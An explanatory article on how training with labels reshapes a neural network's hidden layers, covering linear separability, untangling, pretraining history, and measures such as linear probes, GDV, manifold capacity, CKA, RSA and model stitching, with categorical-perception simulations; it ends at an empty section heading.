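# How training with labels changes a neural network's internal representations: linear separability across layers, and how much change labels require

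## Hidden layers, labels and linear separability

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between those layers. Many networks are trained twice, first on a large body of unlabelled material and then on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as photographs marked "dog" or "cat". The second round makes the network a good classifier, but its effect on the layers between input and output is harder to see. It may change those layers so that they separate dogs from cats that were previously mixed together, or the layers may already separate the two, leaving little to learn except which group has which label.

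### Layers as spaces

The smallest part of a neural network is the unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). Perhaps the most common such function is relu (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units that work in parallel on the same inputs, and the layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers.

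A hidden layer with 500 units produces a list of 500 activations for each input. This list, called the activation vector, is the layer's representation of the input. With the activations as coordinates, each input is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the more two inputs' activations differ, the farther apart their points lie. In a plain network without shortcut connections, each layer computes only from the layer before it, so the later layers can use only the positions of these points.

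The output layer computes one score for each class, where a class is a group of inputs that share a label, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. If h is the activation vector and u and v are the weight vectors for two classes, then, ignoring biases, the first class scores higher where (u − v)·h is positive and the second where it is negative. The points where it equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. Because the output layer can only draw flat boundaries, any nonlinear transformation needed to separate the classes must happen in earlier layers.

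### Four points and a line

Two classes are linearly separable in a layer when a single flat boundary separates all points of one class from all points of the other. The output layer draws only flat boundaries between classes, so any network that classifies its training examples without error has made them linearly separable by its last hidden layer. Separability there is therefore expected, and it is more informative to know how many layers the network needed to reach it and whether the classes were already separable in the same layer before the network received any labels.

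The standard example of two classes that are not linearly separable puts (0,0) and (1,1) in class A, and (0,1) and (1,0) in class B. This is the logical function XOR, "one or the other but not both", which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used in 1969 to show the limits of a single unit. Suppose a line w1x1 + w2x2 + b = 0 divided the classes, with B on the positive side. The points of B would require w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. The points of A would require b < 0 and w1 + w2 + b < 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b < 0. These contradict each other, and putting A on the positive side only reverses the inequalities. Grosse and Ba's lecture slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons*, make the same point geometrically, using convexity. Each side of a line contains the midpoint of any two of its points, but the two classes have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5).

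We now add a hidden layer with two units, h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1). Jurafsky and Martin use these weights.

| Input (x1, x2) | Class | x1 + x2 | Hidden point (h1, h2) | h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | B | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | B | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | A | 2 | (2, 1) | 0 |

The line h1 − 2h2 = 0.5 separates the two points of A from the two points of B.

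Relu makes the classes linearly separable here. Without it, the hidden points would be (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which lie on one straight line with class B in the middle, so no straight cut could separate B from the points at both ends. Relu changes only one of these numbers, raising −1 to 0. This puts the input (0,0) at the origin, and the three points now form a triangle. Stacking layers without a non-linear function could not achieve this, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

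In the example, the hidden layer maps the two members of B to the same point but moves the two members of A further apart, from a distance of about 1.4 to about 2.2. So two classes can become separable while one of them spreads out. Separability is different from compression, in which the members of a class draw together, and measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

Adding dimensions can also make classes linearly separable. Li and Wang (2023), in *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling*, give the example of two concentric circles, one for each class. No line in the plane separates them, but a flat plane does once x² + y² is added as a third coordinate. However, when a layer has more units than there are inputs to divide, a flat boundary can usually separate those inputs under any labelling. Separability is therefore meaningful only if the boundary also works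 for inputs that were not used to fit it, which is one reason to test a linear probe (a linear classifier fitted to the activations of one layer) on new examples.

### Untangling

The idea that classes start out mixed and become separable by a plane comes largely from research on primate vision. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) start with the retina, where about a million cells carry the image to the brain. The response of these cells to an image is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. If the image shows a face, turning the face slightly, moving it or changing the light shifts the point. All the images one face could produce form a continuous curved surface, which they call the object's manifold. The manifolds of two different faces do not cross, but they are folded around each other like two sheets of paper crumpled together, so no plane can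 separate them.

From this they conclude that recognition is hard because of the format of the retina's signal, which usually contains enough information to tell the two faces apart. The stages of the visual pathway, from the primary visual cortex (V1) up to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), reformat the signal until a simple weighted sum, which a single neuron could plausibly compute, can identify the face. They call this process "untangling". The idea carries over easily to artificial networks, where a hidden layer can likewise rearrange the information in the input but cannot add to it.

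The 2007 paper's evidence was suggestive but incomplete. Linear classifiers using the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons could identify an object's category within 300 milliseconds of its appearance, even when its position and size varied. More powerful, non-linear classifiers did not do much better, and the same linear method failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size. However, the paper's pictures of the representations of different faces becoming separable come from 500 simulated IT neurons, whose responses the researchers wrote by hand to resemble published recordings. Nobody knew at the time how to compute such responses from a real image.

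DiCarlo and Cox also distinguish two ways to untangle manifolds. If each unit responded to one face regardless of pose, size and position, each manifold would shrink to a single point. The classes would be separable, but the layer would have lost all information about pose. If the units are only partly tolerant of such changes, the manifolds flatten and lie side by side, so a plane can still separate them and the pose can still be read from the layer. DiCarlo and Cox favour the second as a description of IT. The distinction matters for a network trained with labels because training on a label such as "dog" rewards both kinds of solution equally.

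They expected the brain to learn this flattening largely without supervision. One clue is that successive images on the retina mostly show the same object from slightly different angles, so the brain can use their order to learn which changes preserve an object's identity, without labels. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, apply the same geometry to artificial image classifiers, with classes in place of single objects. A class manifold is the cloud of points that all inputs of one class form in a layer. It covers more variation than the manifold of one face, since the manifold for dogs, for example, includes many different dogs as well as many views of each.

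### Training without labels, then with them

Pretraining without labels takes its targets from the input itself. The oldest version trains a network, called an auto-encoder, to reconstruct its input. One part of the network turns the input into a hidden representation, a second part tries to recover the input from that representation, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. If the hidden layer is large, the network could simply pass every number through unchanged. The denoising auto-encoder prevents this by setting a random subset of the input values to zero and training the network to restore them, which it can do only by using regularities in the data.

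Masked prediction applies the same idea on a larger scale by hiding some words of a sentence or patches of a photograph and training the network to fill them in. Predicting the next word of a text, as language models do, is closely related. The third family of methods trains the network to give nearly the same representation to two views of an image, made by cropping or recolouring it in different ways. These methods need a safeguard, such as pushing the representations of different images apart, because otherwise the network could map every image to one point. The training uses no labels, but whoever chooses the crops and colour changes decides which differences should not matter, and those differences often don't affect the label either.

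Fine-tuning with labels begins by adding a new output layer to the pretrained network, with one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.74 gives a loss of about 0.3, and a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of about 2.3. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A layer's representation changes only if weights in that layer or earlier ones change, so freezing the pretrained layers and training only the output layer leaves the pretrained representations unchanged.

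### Why two stages

Researchers adopted this order of training around 2006, because networks with many hidden layers trained badly when they started from random weights. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained a network one layer at a time. They trained the first layer to model the input images, froze it, and trained each later layer to model the activations of the one below. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network made 1.25% errors, against 1.5% for the best general-purpose networks trained by backpropagation. The labels entered as extra units near the top, and fine-tuning improved the network's ability to generate digits together with their labels. In the same year, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used the modern method, pretraining on unlabelled digits and then applying gentle backpropagation from the labels,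 which reduced the error to between 1.0% and 1.15%.

It was unclear why this helped until Erhan, Bengio and colleagues ran large numbers of controlled comparisons on MNIST in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). With one hidden layer, pretraining cut the test error from 1.81% to 1.41%. The error kept falling up to four hidden layers with pretraining, but rose after two without it. To test whether pretraining helps only by leaving the weights at a convenient size, they drew fresh random weights with the same spread of values as the pretrained ones. Most of the advantage disappeared, which suggests that the size of the weights was not the main reason. They also found that pretrained networks did better on new examples than other networks with the same training error. They concluded that pretraining puts the weights in a region that favours good generalisation, and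 that the weights stay there during training with labels.

However, Erhan and colleagues found that pretraining made classification worse in networks with small hidden layers. They suggest that a small layer has room only for the main ways the inputs vary, which may not be the ways the classes differ.

They also compared the weights before and after fine-tuning. Even after 7.5 million updates from labelled digits, the first layer's weights looked almost the same as before, while the third layer's had changed more. This is weak early evidence that labels do little to the lower layers, because they judged the change by eye, on digits, and looked at weights rather than representations. Small changes in the weights of several layers can add up to a large change in the representation at the top.

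*Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the same period by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, generalizes this. An image contains far more information than its label, so most of the information in the weights should come from modelling the images. Fine-tuning then shifts the category boundaries slightly and "does not need to discover new features". According to the slides, modelling the images first makes sense if whatever in the world caused an image also determines its label, but not if the label depends only on the pixels, for example on whether an even number of them are switched on.

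The four points of the XOR example are that case with two pixels. Class A holds the inputs with an even number of ones. The positions of the unlabelled points count against this grouping, since each point is nearer to both members of the other class than to the other member of its own class. Only the labels show which points belong together. Photographs of dogs and cats are presumably closer to the other extreme, but how close would have to be measured.

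Image research moved away from unlabelled pretraining for some years after 2012, when large labelled collections made it possible to train deep networks on labels from the start. The word "pretrained" has been ambiguous ever since. Li and colleagues, for instance, use it for networks trained on the labels of ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into classes. Most large models today, especially language models, again train first on vast amounts of unlabelled material and then on a far smaller amount of human correction. A finished classifier has separable classes in its last hidden layer however it was trained, so inspecting the finished network alone cannot show how much of this class structure came from the labels and how much was there already. That requires comparing the same layers before and after training on the labels.

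## How class structure in a layer is measured

To find out how training with labels changed a layer, researchers need to measure how well the layer separates the classes and how much it differs from its earlier state. Probes, distance scores and manifold capacity measure the separation and require class labels. Similarity scores measure the change by comparing two layers' activations on the same inputs, so they don't require labels.

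One small example can illustrate most of these measures. In this example, a layer with two units maps three dog inputs to (−10, 1), (0, 1) and (10, 1), and three cat inputs to (−10, 2), (0, 2) and (10, 2). The classes form two parallel rows, and a horizontal line at height 1.5 separates them without error.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a separate linear probe to every layer of a network. The researcher freezes the network so that probing doesn't change it, passes labelled inputs through it and records each activation vector h at the chosen layer. The researcher then fits the probe's weights W and biases b to maximise the probability that softmax(Wh + b) gives the correct labels. This is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

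A probe's score is meaningful only on new inputs, and a counting result that Gherardi (2021), in *Solvable Model for the Linear Separability of Structured Data*, uses as a baseline puts numbers on the reason. Take p points in n dimensions, in general position (no n or fewer of them are linearly dependent), and label each at random as one of two classes. The share of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

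c(n, p) = 2^(1−p) × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, n−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The share is exactly 1 as long as p is no larger than n. It is one half at p = 2n and then drops towards zero, more steeply the larger n is. A boundary that need not pass through the origin counts as one extra dimension, so the four corners of the XOR example have n = 3 and p = 4. The formula gives 7/8, or 14 of the 16 possible labellings, and the two failures are XOR and its reverse.

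A linear classifier on a layer of 4,096 units can separate any labelling of 4,000 points in general position, including a random one. Training accuracy of 100% on those points therefore gives no evidence that the layer distinguishes dogs from cats. With 8,192 points, half of all random labellings are still separable. Layers this wide are common. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed, have a few million activations each, and they fitted their probes to a random subset of these.

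The formula also shows when separability is surprising. The 3s and 7s in MNIST's training images make 12,000 points in 784 dimensions. If their labels were random, the chance that a hyperplane could separate the two classes would be below 10^−2000. Gherardi notes that it is therefore no surprise when a hyperplane fails to separate a set like this. If one did, that would be strong evidence that the labels depend on the positions of the points.

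Accuracy on new inputs can still mislead when those inputs repeat something from the training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this on ELMo, a language model pretrained on unlabelled text. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random tags selectivity.

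A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its slightly better score on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss on the real task. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Word identity seems to be easier to read from the first layer, which would help any probe trained on it.

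*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnaturally easy for a probe that only memorises, because a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, so memorising adds to the bit count.

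*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for looking inside AI models, still defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts their control to hidden states transplanted from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could predict success by recognising the position. The control rules out this shortcut by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

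The problem is less severe with photographs, because a probe trained on randomly labeled photographs learns nothing that helps it label new ones. The problem can return if training and test images share something irrelevant, for example because they are frames from the same video.

### Readable, used, and readable in another way

A high probe score means that a linear classifier can read the label from the layer, but the network itself may not use that information. If the six-input example had a third unit, equal to 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, with all its outgoing weights set to zero, a probe would find it, but the network's answers would not depend on it. To establish that the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on the layer, for instance by erasing the direction the probe found and checking whether the output changes.

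This gap matters most in the middle of a network. Training directly pushes only the last layer to become separable, and Alain and Bengio point out that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Like DiCarlo and Cox, they stress the format of the information over its amount. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file, which hold more information but wouldn't let a person recognize the danger in time.

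A low probe score is also ambiguous. Suppose a layer holds four tight clusters of equal size in the XOR layout, with dogs at one diagonal pair of corners and cats at the other. No line classifies more than 75% of the points correctly, but a classifier that gives each new point the label of its nearest neighbour would get nearly all of them right. A further hidden layer could also use this arrangement, as the relu units did. Linear separability is therefore only one kind of usable structure, though it gets most of the attention because the output layer needs it. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) makes the related criticism that a linear probe on an early layer will nearly always do worse than one on a later layer of another network, even if the early layer comes from the better-trained network.

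Instead of a yes or no, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, define a graded score. A boundary must keep every dog on one side, and the score counts how few cats can be on that side too:

s = 1 − (cats let in) / (number of dogs).

In the XOR example, any half-plane that contains both points of class A contains at least one point of B, so s = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the classes are fully separable. Swapping the classes can change the score. Because every dog has to be on the same side of the boundary, one outlying dog can lower the score a lot.

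Wei and colleagues also prove that an affine map (weights plus biases) does not change the score if it keeps distinct points distinct. Rotating, stretching or skewing a layer's points therefore never changes how separable the classes are. Only the non-linear step or a loss of dimensions can do that. Many of the scores below do change under affine maps that keep points distinct, so a change in them does not always mean that separability has changed.

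### Distances within and between classes

The most direct measure of compression and separation is the ratio of within-class variance to between-class variance. Within-class variance is the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its class. Between-class variance is the average squared distance from the class centres to the overall centre. A small ratio means that classes are tight relative to the distances between them.

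A line separates the two rows of dogs and cats perfectly, but their variance ratio is high enough to suggest badly mixed classes. The within-class variance is 66.7 because the rows are long, and the between-class variance is 0.25 because they lie close together, which gives a ratio of 267. DiCarlo and Cox expected this layout in the inferior temporal cortex, with flattened manifolds lying side by side, so a variance ratio would not detect this kind of untangling.

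Papers on neural collapse, the end state of long label training in which each class shrinks towards a point, often use a version that counts within-class spread only along the directions in which the class centres differ. Here that direction is vertical, and neither row has any vertical spread, so this version gives 0 instead of 267. A value of 0 means complete collapse, although the dogs lie up to 20 units apart. Both versions also average over classes, so with ten classes the ratio can be small even though two of the classes coincide.

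The generalized discrimination value (GDV) uses ordinary distances and tries to make layers of different sizes comparable. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, compute it in three steps. They shift and rescale each unit's activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and halve the results. They average the distances between points of the same class, and separately those between points of different classes. Then, for a layer of D units,

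GDV = (mean within-class distance − mean between-class distance) / √D.

Shuffled labels give about 0, and perfect separation gives −1, which requires two classes that have each shrunk to a point. This is a much stricter condition than linear separability. In tests, two well-separated round clusters scored −0.72, and two that overlapped heavily scored −0.14. With more classes the lowest possible value is higher, because many points cannot all be that far apart when the activations have a fixed variance. For ten classes of equal size it is about −0.75, so values from tasks with different numbers of classes are not strictly comparable.

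The two rows have a GDV of −0.28, a more sensible result than 267, because rescaling each unit shrinks the long horizontal axis. Rotating the whole picture by 45 degrees preserves every distance between points, and a line still divides the classes, but the GDV becomes +0.25. Both units now carry a mixture of the long and short axes, so rescaling them no longer helps. The value can rise above zero because there are so few points. Schilling and colleagues found milder shifts when they applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial data sets. The GDV moved by up to about 0.1 in either direction, against an average value of −0.115. They interpreted these shifts as changes in how separable the classes were. By Wei and colleagues' theorem, linear separability cannot have changed, so the maps changed how compact the classes were relative to the axes.

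Schilling and colleagues argue that training a classifier on a hidden layer distorts the network, which is partly why they prefer their measure, the GDV, to classification accuracy. A probe avoids this problem if its errors aren't backpropagated into the network. The GDV's real advantage is that it has no weights to fit, so it can't overfit the way a probe can.

### Manifold capacity

Capacity measures how many classes a layer could hold before hyperplanes can no longer separate them. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a test that can be run on a computer. The test projects the layer's P class manifolds onto n random dimensions, gives each whole manifold a random plus or minus label, and checks whether a hyperplane through the origin separates the plus manifolds from the minus ones. Over many random projections and labellings,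 the test nearly always fails when n is small and nearly always succeeds when n is large enough. Capacity is P divided by the n at which the test switches from failing to succeeding.

Simulating this is slow, so in practice researchers use a formula from statistical physics that they can evaluate by solving a series of small optimisation problems. It ties capacity to two properties of the manifolds. The radius R is the spread within a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. The dimension D is the number of directions in which a class effectively varies. Approximately,

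capacity = (1 + 1/R²) / D.

With D = 20 and R = 1, the capacity is 2/20 = 0.10, so 100 classes need about 1,000 dimensions. Halving R to 0.5 raises the capacity to 5/20 = 0.25, and the same classes fit into 400. Halving D instead, with R still at 1, gives 0.20. Unlike a probe's accuracy, the formula shows whether a layer improved because its classes shrank in radius or in dimension. It fails for very small manifolds because it grows without limit, while the true maximum is 2, the capacity of single points. This is in line with Gherardi's result that half of all labellings are separable at p = 2n.

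Capacity uses random labels, so it describes how well the layer could support any grouping of its classes, which may not match the task at hand. For example, a layer can separate animals from vehicles perfectly and still have low capacity because the animal classes overlap one another. Capacity is also of little use with only two or three classes. Gherardi argues that a single number like this is incomplete because data sets also differ in how gradually they lose separability as points are added, and capacity alone does not capture this for MNIST.

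### Comparing two layers

The simplest way to compare a layer before and after fine-tuning is cosine similarity. For an input with activation vectors x before and y after, it is x·y / (|x||y|), which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It assumes that each unit represents the same thing in both vectors, which is reasonable for one network at two points in training. The comparison is meaningless between two networks that started from different random weights, because their units have no common order.

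Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids the problem by comparing relations between inputs. The researcher lists the distance between every pair of inputs in one layer, does the same for the other, and correlates the two lists. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines RSA with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. Suppose two dogs lie on a line at 0 and 4 and two cats at 10 and 15, and training moves them to 0, 1, 21 and 23. The classes become much tighter and further apart, and the variance ratio drops from 0.19 to 0.005. The six distances keep the same order, so RSA gives a correlation of 1.

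Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares relations between inputs but uses dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. Write the activations as tables X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either set of points or rescaling it as a whole leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map must give the same result for any two layers with at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent. It would be useless for wide layers, for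 much the same reason as a probe's training accuracy.

The table applies three changes to the six points and compares each result with the original layer.

| Change to the layer | Classes still separable? | Mean cosine | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn all points by 90 degrees about the origin | Yes | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slide the row of cats 30 units to the right | Yes, by the same line | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
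| Exchange the middle dog and the middle cat | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The scores disagree most clearly on the quarter turn, where cosine similarity indicates a complete change and CKA indicates none. Which one is right depends on the later layers, which can easily undo a rotation if they are free to adapt but will produce scrambled output if they stay frozen. The change in the last row is the only one that destroys separability, yet two of the three scores stay at 1.00. This happens because the rows of points are long, so the vertical direction that separates the classes contributes almost nothing to the total variance.

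Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that the problem in the second row is general. Whenever a flat boundary separates two groups of points, moving one group along a direction that preserves the boundary and its margins can reduce CKA to a low limit. Moving a single point far enough also reduces CKA to a low limit. For 10,000 inputs that vary in effect along about 100 directions, moving a typical one very far away lowers CKA to about 0.001 by their formula, though the other 9,999 points have not moved. They also adjusted networks to give high or low CKA scores almost at will while barely changing the networks' outputs.

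Unrelated layers can also score as similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the CKA of two independent representations is well above zero and grows with the number of units d relative to the number of inputs n. For noise of equal strength in every direction, the baseline is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated layers of 1,000 units compared on 1,000 inputs would score around 0.5. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers raises the score further, and more so for deeper networks. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle the order of the inputs for one layer, recompute the score each time, and count as zero any score that shuffling often reaches.

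They applied this to the claim that networks converge on the same representation as they grow, and the convergence largely disappeared from CKA-type scores. Agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained. In studies of fine-tuning, a wide layer compared on a few hundred images may seem to have changed less than it did.

Other recent results on similarity scores are mixed. In brain recordings from people viewing scenes, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that RSA and CKA scores for different brain areas correlated at 0.91, although CKA gave one higher visual area too high a score relative to the early ones. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that image classifiers' representations were more alike for images on which the networks disagreed than for images on which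 they agreed, so high similarity does not guarantee the same behaviour. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that none of the common scores suits points on strongly curved surfaces, and class manifolds may well be strongly curved.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Bansal and colleagues connect the lower layers of network B to the upper layers of network A through one simple layer, usually linear, and train only this layer, on the task's labels. The stitching penalty is the error of the joined network minus the error of A alone. If A has 7% error and the joined network has 9%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. To check that the stitching layer was not solving the task by itself, they stitched an untrained network to a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially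 in later layers.

Stitching and CKA gave different results for the same networks. When networks differed only in their random starting weights, the stitching penalty was at most 3 points at any layer, while CKA varied with the architecture and task and could fall to 0. The two methods also disagreed about networks trained with and without labels. Bansal and colleagues favor stitching because adding 1,000 random, useless units to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitch can learn to ignore them. The penalty is also directional, so it can show that one network's layers are better than another's, whereas CKA can show only that they differ.

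However, a stitch may succeed even when the two networks have learned entirely different tasks, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. In one experiment, the lower network had learned to classify plain squares by colour, and the upper network had learned to recognise grey handwritten digits. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on digits, and 100% accurate on the coloured squares when it received them through a stitch. Smith and colleagues then replaced the lower network with ten random vectors, each surrounded by noisy copies, and these also stitched successfully.

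A stitch trained on labels needs little more than well-separated clusters, because it can map each cluster to the representation the upper layers use for that class. A low stitching penalty between versions of a network from before and after fine-tuning would show that the upper layers can still sort the classes from the earlier representation, but the two versions might use quite different cues to separate dogs from cats.

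Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and construct a second input that produces almost the same activations in the lower network. They train the stitch on these artificial inputs and test it on real images. If the upper network relies on cues that the lower one ignores, the two inputs can have similar activations in the lower network but different ones in the upper network, and the stitch performs poorly on real images. On small-image classifiers, this test found differences that ordinary stitching had missed, including between standard networks and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to their input.

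## Small networks trained first without labels, then with corrective feedback

Cognitive scientists ran some of the earliest simulations comparing a hidden layer before and after training with labels. They wanted to model categorical perception, the finding that after people learn to sort things into classes, members of the same class often look more alike to them and members of different classes look more different. Their networks first learned a set of stimuli without labels, then learned the class names from corrective feedback. At each stage the researchers measured the distances between the stimuli in the hidden layer. The inputs were artificial, so they knew exactly how the classes were arranged at the start.

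### Lines sorted into short and long

Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, represented lines of length 1 to 8 on a network's eight input units, using six codings built from two basic codes. In the place code, a single active unit marks the length, so line 4 is 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. In the thermometer code, every unit up to the line's length is active, so line 4 is 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0. Each code also had a coarse version, in which activity spills over to neighbouring units, and a version with lateral inhibition, in which an active unit suppresses its neighbours.

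In the plain place code, any two lines are the same distance apart (√2), so line 4 is no closer to line 3 than to line 8. In the plain thermometer code, the distance is the square root of the difference in length, and the fifth unit is enough to separate lines 1 to 4 from lines 5 to 8. Harnad and colleagues call the thermometer code more "iconic", meaning that it preserves more of the structure of real lines.

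The network first learned to reproduce its input (auto-association) through one hidden layer of 2 to 12 units. Harnad and colleagues calculated the Euclidean distance between the hidden activation vectors for all 28 pairs of lines. They then added a ninth output unit for the name, with one value for lines 1 to 4 and another for lines 5 to 8, and trained the network to reproduce and name each line at the same time. For each coding, they trained 50 auto-association networks and used each as the starting point for 10 naming networks.

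In all six codings, almost every distance within a class shrank and almost every distance between classes grew, a pattern called "warping". Warping persisted with 12 hidden units, more than the number of inputs, so it did not require squeezing the eight inputs into a few hidden units. Adding units did push all the points further apart and weaken the compression. Warping also appeared, on a smaller scale, in networks that stopped training as soon as they had separated the classes, so it did not require training long past that point.

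In a third check, Harnad and colleagues compared networks trained only on auto-association with an independent group trained on both tasks. The effect was much smaller and did not appear in every coding, which means that much of the warping in the main experiment depends on comparing a network with its own earlier state. The paper describes reloading only the weights between the hidden layer and the output before the naming stage, so the weights from the input may have started afresh, although the plots trace each line from the position where auto-association had left it. If those weights did start afresh, part of the change in distance came from learning auto-association a second time.

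In a second study, reported in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995) extended the task to 12 lines and three classes (short, medium and long), with three hidden units. They wanted to rule out the possibility that warping occurs only with two classes, or only because the shortest and longest lines are at the ends of the scale. The results were much the same for all six codings.

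### Four causes of the warping

The network had three hidden units, each with an activation between 0 and 1, so it represented every line as a point inside a cube. Harnad and colleagues could therefore watch the points move during training. They traced the warping to four factors.

Naming starts from the positions that auto-association gives the hidden points. Auto-association requires the network to distinguish all the lines, so it pushes their hidden points as far apart as the cube allows. In the 1991 study, it moved the points for the eight lines in the plain place code to the corners. Naming then has to bring some of them back together.

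Another factor is movement towards linear separability. The place code does not favour putting short lines on one side of the cube. There are 70 ways to choose four of a cube's eight corners, and a plane can separate the chosen four from the rest in only 14: the six faces, and the eight sets made of one corner and its three neighbours. If auto-association sends the lines to corners at random, a plane can separate short from long only one time in five. In the other cases, training with labels has to move points across the cube. Some networks got stuck during this movement and never learned the names.

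The eight inputs are linearly independent in the place code, so a hyperplane can separate them under any labelling. The classes become inseparable inside the network only because unlabelled training compresses the inputs into three dimensions without regard to their labels.

The third factor pushes hidden points away from the plane between the classes. Harnad and colleagues describe this force as falling off exponentially with a point's distance from the plane. This follows from the logistic function, which maps the naming unit's summed input to a value between 0 and 1. For a unit trained on squared error, the correction for a point on the boundary is about 390 times as large as for a correctly sorted point whose summed input is 4. Lines near the boundary therefore move most, while those well inside their class hardly move.

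The last factor, the iconicity of the coding, affects the other three. Thermometer codes keep neighbouring lines close together during auto-association, so their internal representations are already ordered by length when naming begins, and the network learns the classes faster and more reliably.

Iconicity also determines whether labels affect unlabelled inputs. In one version of the 12-line task, Harnad and colleagues named only the lines at the ends of each class (1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 12). A network with the coarse thermometer code also sorted the six unnamed lines correctly, but a network with the plain place code did not. In the place code, the unit for line 2 is active only when line 2 appears, so errors on the other lines never adjust that unit's weights. In the thermometer code, line 2 shares active units with all the other lines, so its internal representation moves with theirs.

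### When the classes are already separable

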